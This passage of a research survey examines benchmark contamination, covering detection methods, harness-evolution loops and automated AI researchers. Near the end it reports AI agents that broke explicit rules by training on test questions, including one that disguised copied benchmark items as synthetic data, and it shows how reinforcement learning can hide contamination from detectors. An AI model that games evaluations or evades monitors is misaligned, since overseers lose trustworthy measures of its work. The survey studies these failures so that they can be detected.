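where the sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20. In a ten-token text, the score is then the average over two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the logs are −3.91 and −3.00 and the score is −3.45. After training on the text, the two lowest probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.40, which gives −1.06. With a threshold of −2, the method would class the text as unseen before training and as seen afterwards.

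*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a text made up of common words can get a high Min-K% score even if the model never trained on it. If the text's two lowest token probabilities are 0.25 and 0.35, the score is −1.22 and the method flags it. A later version, Min-K%++, corrects for this by comparing each token's log-probability with the average over all the tokens that could have come next. This requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, which closed models don't provide.

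Researchers usually report the accuracy of these methods as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Shi and colleagues reported an average of 0.72 for Min-K%, with better results on larger models and longer texts.

That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy. Their test collection, WikiMIA, pairs Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 (seen) with articles created after the start of 2023 (unseen), and the two groups differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in whether the model saw them. According to research that Braun reviews, a classifier can separate them well from the text alone, without querying the model. When other researchers compared texts from the training and test portions of the same corpus, on models of up to 12 billion parameters, membership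 inference did barely better than chance. They attributed this to training on very large corpora about once, and to near-duplicates that blur the line between seen and unseen text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs between 0.52 and 0.63 for Min-K% and Min-K%++ across five open models.

### The order of the test file

Signals too weak to classify a single item can still be combined across a whole benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to do this that also gives a valid p-value. Most benchmarks list their questions in no particular order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than any other. Memorising the file would create that preference.

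In the basic version, the researcher computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. If b of the random orders score higher than the published one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If 3 of 99 shuffles beat the published order, p is 0.04. With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01 however strong the evidence, and each extra shuffle means running the model over the whole file again. So Oren and colleagues also made a version that splits the file into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

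They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the seven sets that appeared 10 times or more, every p-value was below one in ten billion. In further experiments, the limit of reliable detection was about four copies. In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, 10 copies or fewer barely raised the score, so at that scale the test should catch contamination before it raises scores much, though nobody has shown that this holds for larger models.

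Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, which is borderline significant given that they ran about thirty tests.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks, with very different results. At a significance level of 0.001, it found contamination in every 7-billion-parameter model tested except the base version of Gemma. These results are valid only if the order of items in each file is arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, the published order is easier to predict than a shuffled one, even for an uncontaminated model. The result for base Gemma counts against this explanation, since the same file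 should have caused a false positive there too. A stronger check is to run the test on a model that can't have been trained on the benchmark. Oren and colleagues used one trained only on medical literature, and the test produced no false positives on the benchmarks they reported individually. But MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, consists of many separate files, and they had to drop 14 of them because the test flagged models that had almost certainly never been trained on them.

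Even with a shuffled file, the test detects contamination only if the model trained on the file itself, with the items in roughly the same order. It misses paraphrases, items scattered across different web pages, and files that someone reordered before training.

### Outputs only

The simplest test that doesn't require token probabilities is to cut an item short and ask the model to finish it, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500. Completing many items word for word is strong evidence that the model saw them in training, unless the text is so formulaic that any competent model could complete it. Failure to complete an item is much weaker evidence that the model never saw it. A model can retain enough of a text to answer a question about it without being able to recite it, especially if it saw the text only once.

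Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed an audit that asks a model for one token at a time. The auditor gives the model the beginning of an item and records whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeats the test with extracts from three similar items placed in front. The extra examples usually help on unfamiliar material, because they show the model what this kind of text looks like. They are more likely to cause errors on memorised material, where the model's predictions were mostly right already.

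The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In an illustration with a small open model, the examples corrected 2 predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong on a patent text from the training data, a score of 0.85. On a patent from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, a score of 0.09. Only about one prediction in ten changes, so the audit concentrates on 16 positions per item where the preceding words also occur in the examples. Auditing a hundred items then takes at most 3,200 calls to the model.

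Lau and colleagues compared methods on 11 open models with known training data, at thresholds intended to flag about 5% of unseen datasets.

| Method | Access needed | Unseen datasets flagged | Seen datasets detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 10 of 179 | 16 of 129 |
| Average log-probability | Token probabilities | 11 of 179 | 21 of 129 |
| CoDeC (effect of added examples on log-probabilities) | Token probabilities | 9 of 179 | 110 of 129 |
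| Completing truncated texts | Outputs | 8 of 168 | 51 of 129 |
| Lau and colleagues' audit | Outputs | 9 of 179 | 116 of 129 |

The comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA, because most of the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones. Lau and colleagues dealt with this better than most by fine-tuning models on randomly chosen datasets, so that exposure didn't depend on date. The audit's AUC for whole datasets then fell from 0.95 to 0.86, while Min-K% rose from 0.60 to 0.88, since fine-tuning on a small collection leaves a much stronger trace than pre-training does. They also showed that the audit responds to exposure by training a model on GSM8K (a set of grade-school maths problems), MBPP, both or neither. The audit gave the higher score to whichever dataset the model had trained on, and its scores didn't distinguish the two after training on both or neither.

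The audit did not work on commercial models. Without the extra examples, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text about 93% of the time. Opus got the maximum contamination score on MATH-500 because three predictions changed in a single document. Scores for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate older material from texts written in 2026. Lau and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models improve, because a model that already predicts nearly every token correctly leaves few predictions for the examples to change. The audit also relies on a feature that lets users write the start of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn it for newer models.

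### New and altered versions of a benchmark

All these methods look for traces of exposure. Another approach is to measure how exposure affects the score, by testing the model on new problems that are as similar as possible to the old ones. This requires only the model's outputs.

GSM1k, from 2024, is a well-known set of new problems commissioned to match GSM8K. Braun lists the properties that were matched: how often people solve the problems, how many steps a solution takes and how large the answers are. GSM-Symbolic, from the same year, turns GSM8K's own problems into templates so that researchers can fill in new names and numbers.

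If a model does worse on the new version, it may have memorised the original. The new problems may instead be harder in ways that the matching didn't capture. For example, larger numbers make arithmetic harder even when the method is the same. Or the model may be brittle, using a method that works on one style of wording and fails on others, even if it never saw the test.

Suppose a model solves 92% of 1,000 old problems and 84% of 1,000 new ones. The drop of 8 points has a standard error of about 1.4, so it is very unlikely to be chance. We can estimate how much of it comes from difficulty by testing a reference model that finished training before anyone published the old problems. If that model falls from 70% to 66%, the new set seems to be about 4 points harder, which leaves 4 points for memorisation. But the standard error of that remainder is about 2.5, assuming independent errors, so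 it could easily be zero. The correction also assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one is so much stronger.

Researchers who control the training, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, can make a cleaner comparison by trying the altered problems on a matching model that never saw the originals. The makers of a new benchmark could write all the problems together, publish a random half and keep the rest private, so that the halves differ in difficulty only by chance.

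If a model's score doesn't drop, that is also ambiguous, because a contaminated model can keep its advantage on items it wasn't trained on. Rewording the tasks barely changed the advantage of Singh's contaminated models, and Olmo 3 gained about as much on the half of MuSR that Spiesberger and colleagues hadn't duplicated as on the half they had.

### Reasoning models

Reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train reasoning models, can remove the evidence of contamination while leaving most of the benefit. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary data plus half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then tested whether ten detection methods could distinguish the half of each benchmark used in training from the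 other half. The methods had to use the model's own responses because outsiders wouldn't have the worked answers. One of the methods, LiRA, compares the model with a second model and assumes that the tester knows what kind of data was used in training.

| Training | Average score | AUC of average log-probability | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5% | – | – |
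| Contaminated fine-tuning | 47.2% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Contaminated fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 0.61 | 0.80 |

After reinforcement learning on clean data, the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than the uncontaminated one, but detection was much less reliable. After a longer run of 156 steps, which is still short for a reasoning model, Min-K% and other methods that need no second model performed close to chance.

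Reinforcement learning made the model more confident on all the questions, but its confidence rose more on the unseen ones, where it had more room to rise. This closed the gap between seen and unseen questions that the detection methods rely on, even though the model hadn't forgotten the questions it had seen. Wang and colleagues traced this to clipping, a limit on updates that is also central to the dispute over random rewards and Qwen2.5. When they removed the limit, the AUC of average log-probability stayed at 0.73. Many reinforcement learning methods use such a limit, so the problem is probably widespread.

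A developer who contaminates a finished reasoning model leaves even less evidence. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which already reasons step by step, on benchmark questions with full reasoning. Its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost all the detection methods performed close to chance. The model had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, and, as with MuSR, comparing two halves won't reveal a leak that helps with both.

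Lau and colleagues found that their audit still worked after post-training. Most of the models they checked had gone through fine-tuning or training on human preferences, and the contamination dated from pre-training, so this result need not contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. Nobody has yet shown that the audit works after the kind of training Wang and colleagues studied.

### Can a detector prove exposure?

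*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model was Trained on Your Data*, a 2025 position paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues, identifies the false positive rate as the main difficulty. Proving that a model was trained on a text requires knowing how often the attack flags that same text in models that were not trained on it. For a commercial model, measuring this would require repeating the training without the text, which is far too expensive. Researchers instead use other texts that the model can't have been trained on, but these differ from the original in date, subject or style, and the attack may be detecting those differences.

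Oren and colleagues' test avoids the problem. Shuffling the file shows how the model treats orders it has never seen, so the false positive rate can be derived mathematically, provided that the published order is arbitrary. Randomly splitting the items before training or planting random marker strings in the test files would have the same advantage. The long verbatim completions from Qwen2.5 are also convincing, because chance can't plausibly produce so many.

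Some researchers hope to detect test items more reliably from the model's internal activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to separate suspect items from items the model can't have seen. But a probe will use any difference between the two groups, including differences in topic. Braun notes that one earlier probe reached an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, where the two groups are split by date. It reached only 0.54 and 0.52 on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with one or two copies of a test, where dates played no part. The position of the activations also matters, because a probe that uses those from after the answer may only be detecting that the model can solve the problem, which is what contamination is supposed to explain.

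Braun designed a procedure to subtract differences unrelated to exposure, and it worked in simulations. On real models, the estimate of what to subtract was 1.3 to 1.6 times as variable as the chance variation the procedure tested against. Including this extra uncertainty raised the p-value of one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The procedure found nothing in models with known contamination, and Braun did not conclude whether activations carry a usable sign of familiarity. Access to a model's weights therefore doesn't yet solve the detection problem, though this is a single study with few copies of each test, and heavier contamination might still show up.

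### Selecting clean items

People who want to compare several models need a set of test items that mostly didn't leak, but they may not need to know which items did. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing such a set.

The procedure starts with a calibration set of items known to be in the training data of every model under comparison. For each candidate item and each model, it computes a memorisation score such as Min-K% and counts how many calibration items score no higher than the candidate. If 2 out of 99 do, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, which is evidence that the model didn't train on the candidate. The procedure keeps each item's largest p-value across all the models, so an item with values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 counts as 0.40 and probably won't be selected. It then corrects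 for the tendency of the largest of several p-values to be high, and selects items using a standard method for multiple testing.

If the user sets a limit of 10%, Liu and colleagues' procedure guarantees that the expected share of contaminated items in the selection will be at most 10% as the pool of candidates grows. This is an average, so a particular selection of 200 items could contain more than 20 contaminated ones. In a simulation with four models and the same limit, the simpler approach of selecting items separately for each model and keeping those selected for all four gave a set that was 37% contaminated, compared with 4% for their procedure.

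The guarantee depends most on the assumption that the models memorised the calibration items about as strongly as the contaminated candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest taking calibration items from sources that developers disclose or routinely use, such as Wikipedia or the public training sets of benchmarks, and matching them by topic and length. But a model may have been trained on a famous training set dozens of times and on a leaked test item only once. The leaked item would then look clean compared with the calibration set, and the method would accept too many like it.

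The procedure also discards many clean items. With 16 models derived from Pythia-6.9B and a limit of 10%, it kept 45% of the clean items when it used Min-K%++ and 13% when it used average log-probability. The experiments used models fine-tuned on the test items, and Lau and colleagues' results suggest that exposure during pre-training would be much harder to detect. The procedure doesn't cover paraphrases or translations, so a clean selection means only that the exact items were absent.

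### What a negative result shows for a closed model

For most closed models, outsiders can't access the training corpus, full token probabilities or activations. That leaves completion tests, audits like the one by Lau and colleagues, and comparisons with new problems.

How strongly a negative result counts against contamination depends on how often the method detects contamination when it is present. Suppose an auditor initially puts the probability that a model trained on a benchmark at 50%. With the detection rates in Lau and colleagues' comparison, a negative result from Min-K% would lower that probability to 48%, the model's failure to complete truncated items would lower it to 39%, and a negative result from their own audit would lower it to about 10%. However, these rates come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the audit broke down on the commercial models they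 tried. Its detection rate on those models is unknown, so a negative result is very weak evidence that they are uncontaminated.

Testing a model on new problems can limit how much memorisation could have inflated its benchmark score. If a model solves 80% of 1,000 old problems and 79% of 1,000 equally difficult new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the drop extends to about 4.5 points, so memorising the old problems is unlikely to have added more than that. If the developer claims a gain of 15 points over the previous model, memorisation probably doesn't explain most of it, but it could explain all of a 3-point gain. The comparison can't detect the effect of training on material similar to the benchmark if that training raised both scores equally.

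## Test feedback in the improver's prompts and memory

The detection methods covered so far look for test items that a model absorbed in training. An automatic improver can also put test information into a system without training, by writing it into the harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which an improver edits the harness, which researchers call harness evolution, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*.

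In each round, an agent attempts a batch of tasks with the current harness, and unit tests mark each attempt as passed or failed. A second agent reads the transcripts and test results and writes reports on why attempts failed. A third, the meta agent, reads those reports and edits the harness. After the last round, the loop keeps the harness version with the highest score.

### From a failure report to a prompt

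Suppose that the meta agent gets this (invented) failure report:

> Task 17, monthly sales summary: FAILED. The test expected a March total of 4,182.50 and got 4,310.00. The agent counted three refunded orders, which the log marks with status code R7.

A good response would be to add a line to the prompt telling the agent to check how a log marks refunds before adding anything up. That would help with many companies' logs. But the meta agent might instead make one of these edits:

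- **Prompt:** "In sales logs, leave out rows with status R7."
- **Stored skill:** a script for monthly summaries that deletes R7 rows and adds up the rest.
- **Retrieved note:** "The March total should be 4,182.50. If you get 4,310.00, you have included refunds." The agent sees this note only when a task mentions a sales log.

With any of the three, the agent will probably pass task 17 in the next round. If task 17 also counts towards the final score, the score goes up, even though the agent is no better at handling a log that marks refunds differently. A test for memorised training data wouldn't detect this, because no model weights have changed. Nobody has broken a rule, since the meta agent's job was to read failure reports and fix the failures. The retrieved note is especially easy to miss, because someone who reviews the main prompt won't see it.

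A meta agent's edits can include facts about individual tasks. For a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, the meta agent in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments wrote the correct tokenizer setting and facts about the dataset's configuration and columns into the prompt. The agent had failed the task in round 1 and passed it in rounds 2, 4 and 5. For a task about building a compiler, the meta agent recorded the exact version of a program to install first. The notes were sometimes wrong. On a retrieval task, the stored memory led the agent towards a bad setting, and the agent failed four times before the meta agent corrected the advice.

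### Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues criticized earlier researchers on harness evolution for improving and scoring their harnesses on the same tasks, and for not checking whether simply making more attempts at each task would have worked as well.

To test both points, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. They gave each model a minimal harness with one tool, a command line. They compared four ways to spend a budget of five rounds or attempts, averaging the results over two runs. For harness evolution, they used a published system called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE).

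| Method | Use of the budget | Without unit tests | With unit tests | With unit tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
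| Harness scaling | Revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

The first two columns of results are pass@1, the share of tasks passed when only one final answer counts. With unit tests available, harness evolution raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and parallel sampling raised it by 14.4. Parallel sampling didn't improve the agent. The agent made five attempts, and the tests were used to select a correct one if there was one. When the agent had to choose among its attempts without the tests, the gain was only 4.1 points. A user with a new task has no hidden tests to choose with, so they should not expect a pass rate of 82.0%.

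The comparison between 69.7% and 82.0% is also a little unfair to harness evolution, because its score counts only one attempt with the final harness. When success on any of five attempts counts, the gap shrinks to 3 points. Harness evolution still scores lower, so Wang and colleagues' advice to compare it with repeated attempts is sound.

### What 34 held-out tasks can show

To examine the other complaint, Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average on the final test was 63.2% both before and after harness evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues contrasted this with the gains on tasks that had also guided the search, and concluded that the edits contained task-specific shortcuts and that the method was prone to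 severe overfitting.

The data are too noisy to support that conclusion. With two runs of 34 tasks, one attempt changes the score by 1.5 points, so the changes for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini amount to about one attempt each. Suppose two attempts at the same task with the same harness give different results 15% of the time, which roughly fits the gap between one attempt and five in the table. The difference between two harnesses on 34 tasks then has a standard error of about 4.7 points for one model and 2.7 points for the average of three, so the flat result is compatible with a true gain of 5 points.

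The 2.1-point gain on all 89 tasks was also small to begin with. The same calculation gives the three-model average a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gain could be chance. GPT-5.4 mini's score with the unmodified starting harness differed by 2.5 points between the experiments with and without unit tests. Wang and colleagues would have needed about 250 test tasks to measure a 2-point gain with a standard error of 1 point, even with three models and two runs each. They also had only 10 tasks for choosing the best version, each worth 10 points, so they could easily have passed over a better harness.

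With double the budget for Opus 4.6, the contrast was larger. The score on shared tasks rose from 68.5% to 73.6%, while the score on held-out tasks went from 63.3% to 63.0%. This points towards overfitting, but the difference between the two changes is still only about one standard error.

The edits provide mixed evidence. The task-specific notes about datasets and program versions came from harness scaling, which revises a separate harness for each task. Under harness evolution, the meta agent usually began with general rules, such as producing output early and copying fragile files before changing them. These rules may not help much, but they aren't leaked answers. Wang and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the small gains, including that a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most tasks these models can solve.

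The study provides good evidence that this form of harness evolution was a poor use of computation on Terminal-Bench, but only weak evidence that it overfitted.

### Borrowed harnesses

AHE normally includes an "explore agent", which searches outside sources for harnesses that others have tuned to the benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched it off because they wanted to test whether the loop could learn from feedback, and a borrowed harness would have made that impossible to tell.

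It could also have undone their separation of tasks. Someone who tuned a harness on all 89 tasks may have written facts about the 34 test tasks into it. An improver that downloads this harness gets those facts even if its own loop never uses the test tasks. With the component switched off, the results apply only to a reduced version of AHE. The full system might have scored higher, whether legitimately or through leakage.

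### Adapting to one game at a time

Wang and colleagues got much better results on long games. They tested three versions of an agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, starting from VISTA, an existing harness for visual games, with its memory switched off. One version could only revise its strategy during a game, another could also write notes for itself, and a third could write notes, skills and tools. Each had up to 2,000 actions per game, and scores were higher for finishing more levels and using fewer actions.

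| Model | Fixed harness | Memory only | Memory, skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

These gains are too large and consistent to be noise. With Opus 4.8, the full version beat the fixed harness on 19 games and lost on 4. One game shows how tools could help. GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the size of the symbols on the screen. With memory alone, it was still stuck on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions.

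The gains were smaller on five games from EdgeBench, a benchmark in which agents can play for up to 12 hours. The best score reached during a run rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well an agent can work out an unfamiliar game by playing it, so learning about the scored game was not a leak, as it would be on Terminal-Bench. The agent learned from the game's responses, as a human player would, and every action counted against it. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent learns a game better when it can build its own tools.

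Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a harness evolved on one game helps with another. Saving the notes, restarting the same game and reporting the second score as a first attempt would be leakage.

### Keeping task details out of the harness

Other developers try to filter out task-specific edits. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between the meta agent and the harness. The gate rejects any edit that names a task, a test function or a private symbol from the code under test. It also rejects any program branch triggered by words found only in particular tasks. The remaining edits should be general rules, each with a condition that the agent can check on a task it has never seen.

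The gate would stop a script that looks for R7, but it might not stop the advice that "totals in sales logs usually exclude returned goods", which mentions nothing specific but still comes from the answer to task 17. That advice might be useful elsewhere, but the only way to find out is to test it on new tasks.

Zhang and colleagues evolved their harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 54% to 66% on the tasks used for evolution, and they report that the harness also helped on the held-out tasks. With 450 tasks and the same assumptions as before, the standard error for one model would be about 1.3 points, so this test is far more informative than one with 34 tasks. However, all 500 tasks come from the same 12 projects. A note about how Django runs its tests could help with dozens of held-out Django tasks without helping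 in any other codebase.

A stricter test uses a different benchmark. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tests on held-out tasks and on five benchmarks not used in the first stage of evolution. Each training batch also mixes tasks from five fields, so a trick that works in only one field is less likely to survive. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) uses separate tasks for evolving the harness, accepting changes and final testing, then tests the finished harness, unchanged, on datasets from other sources.

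### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested an improvement loop in which the improver gets scores but no failure reports. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models. The ten kinds of behaviour included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests).

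Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read the literature, wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes and submitted the trained model for scoring. Each attempt began in a fresh session, so the agents passed on what they had learned through memory files, a shared forum and a leaderboard.

The agents could optimise against three to five named benchmarks per problem. Their briefing gave the untrained model's score on each benchmark and a short hint on how to raise it. After each attempt, the evaluator returned a score for each benchmark and a pass or fail on general capability. It returned no test items, so the agents could not get anything like the report on task 17 from it.

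For each problem, the researchers stored one further benchmark in a user account that only the evaluator could read. They also held back two other checks. One was to repeat the training on larger models. The other was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in each.

The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved:

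closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the untrained model scores 0.60 and the trained model 0.80, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents could optimise against. These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Each leaderboard's top method also beat the untrained model on the sealed benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods beat the untrained models in almost all the Petri audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

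This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements, but the sealed benchmarks varied in how different they were from the ones in use. The sealed test for power seeking was a set of other games from the same benchmark, and the one for privacy was a benchmark's section on European data protection law. Most of the sealed benchmarks were also public, and the agents could search the web, so file permissions alone couldn't keep them from reading about the tests. Chen and colleagues relied on an AI monitor to reject training programs that used benchmark data, and a later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The researchers also used the sealed benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to try in the Petri audits and on the larger models, so Petri is the cleaner test.

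#### Gains that did not carry over

Chen and colleagues also tested a team of agents that had only one benchmark to optimise. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised against, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

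The same thing happened with jailbreaks, where three teams of eight agents optimised against a different benchmark per team. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On other refusal benchmarks, the average change for each team's winner was within 0.03 of zero. This is much stronger evidence of overfitting than the Terminal-Bench experiment provides, because the original gains were so large. The agents never saw a test item, so hiding the items is not enough to prevent overfitting when an improver can try hundreds of methods against one narrow measure.

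Even with several benchmarks, methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard didn't always do better in audits. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the deception leaderboard, using Petri scores, where lower is safer. The score fell from 8.1 near the bottom to 5.4 in the middle, but the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 5.6, 2.5 and 2.1, so nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. The agents may have started fitting the benchmarks, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Chen and colleagues say that eight methods are too few to settle this.

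In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising against Petri itself, so this result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the earlier audits.

### Preference leakage

Petri's judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agents that designed the training were also Claude models. A judge may favour systems shaped by a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the clearest form of this problem, in which one model writes training data for a "student" and the same model or a related one then judges the student's answers. The student picks up the style of the model that wrote its training data, and the judge rewards that style even if the answers are no better.

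They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 to write answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set. Then they compared the students in pairs, with each student's teacher acting as a judge. If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to student i, the excess for student i is

[WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j), where AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2.

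The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. It would be zero if the judges agreed. These are the averages over two benchmarks:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
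| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in four of the six comparisons and almost absent in the other two. Every large score involves Gemini, so the results don't show that all judges favour their own students. The score measures only how much two judges disagree. It can't show which one is biased, or how much of the disagreement comes from reasonable differences about what makes a good answer.

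In further tests with Mistral students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 19.3% when one model had inherited its training from the other, 8.9% for models from the same series and 2.8% for models from the same family but a different series. The score also rose with the share of training data that came from the related model. This pattern fits Li and colleagues' explanation well. They studied training data, not prompts, but a model that writes a harness could pass on its style in the same way.

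Using separate data for training and testing doesn't remove this problem. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model at a food-delivery company that learns from its own failures. The failures used for training are kept separate from the evaluation cases. But an outside AI model helps identify the failures and write the corrections, and inspection of this kind also produces one of the main measures of success, the rate of bad cases. That rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds. Accuracy in a simulator, which checks whether actions such as refunds actually happened, rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

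Some of the difference may come from preference leakage, or the inspection may catch faults that the simulator can't. Customer satisfaction is a more independent check. It rose from 4.6 points below the level of the system being replaced to 1.7 points above it, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to inspection scores.

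## AI agents that train models on the test

The most effective training data for a public benchmark is its own questions and answers, which an AI agent with web access can easily find online. This is why Anthropic had a monitor check its automated researchers' training programs. When the agent improving a model also builds the training set, test items can end up in the model's weights within hours, and the person who asked for a better model may never look at the data.

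### PostTrainBench

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, measured how well agents can do post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a useful assistant. Each agent got one of four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B) and ten hours on a single H100 GPU to raise its score on one benchmark. There were seven benchmarks:

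- AIME 2025 and GSM8K (mathematics)
- GPQA (graduate-level science)
- HumanEval (Python)
- BFCL (calling software functions)
- ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing)
- HealthBench-Easy (medical advice)

The agents had unrestricted internet access but no starter code or training data. The strongest agents attempted each of the 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks three times, for 84 runs per agent.

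The instructions prohibited agents from training on the benchmark's questions or answers, changing the evaluation script, or starting from a different model. Afterwards, a judge agent running GPT-5.1 Codex read the code from each run. If it found cheating, the run received the score of the untrained base model.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in *PostTrainBench*, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their developers averaged 51.1%. The paper's ICML 2026 version gives 27.9% for the best agent. Much of the improvement over the base models probably came from better-formatted answers. The base models averaged only 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised their overall average to 18.1% without any training.

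### Four routes into the training set

Most agents accounted for the rule against training on the test and looked for other data, but Rank and colleagues still report 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in its 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The contamination occurred in four ways.

The simplest method was to download the benchmark and train a model on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated the data ten times. Its code included a comment that this was "to overfit to GPQA".

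Some agents instead copied test items into scripts that supposedly generated synthetic data. Opus 4.6 labelled part of one script as an exact copy of BFCL samples 69 and 70 with the correct answers. In another case, it added `_custom` to function names but kept the same logic, descriptions and tests.

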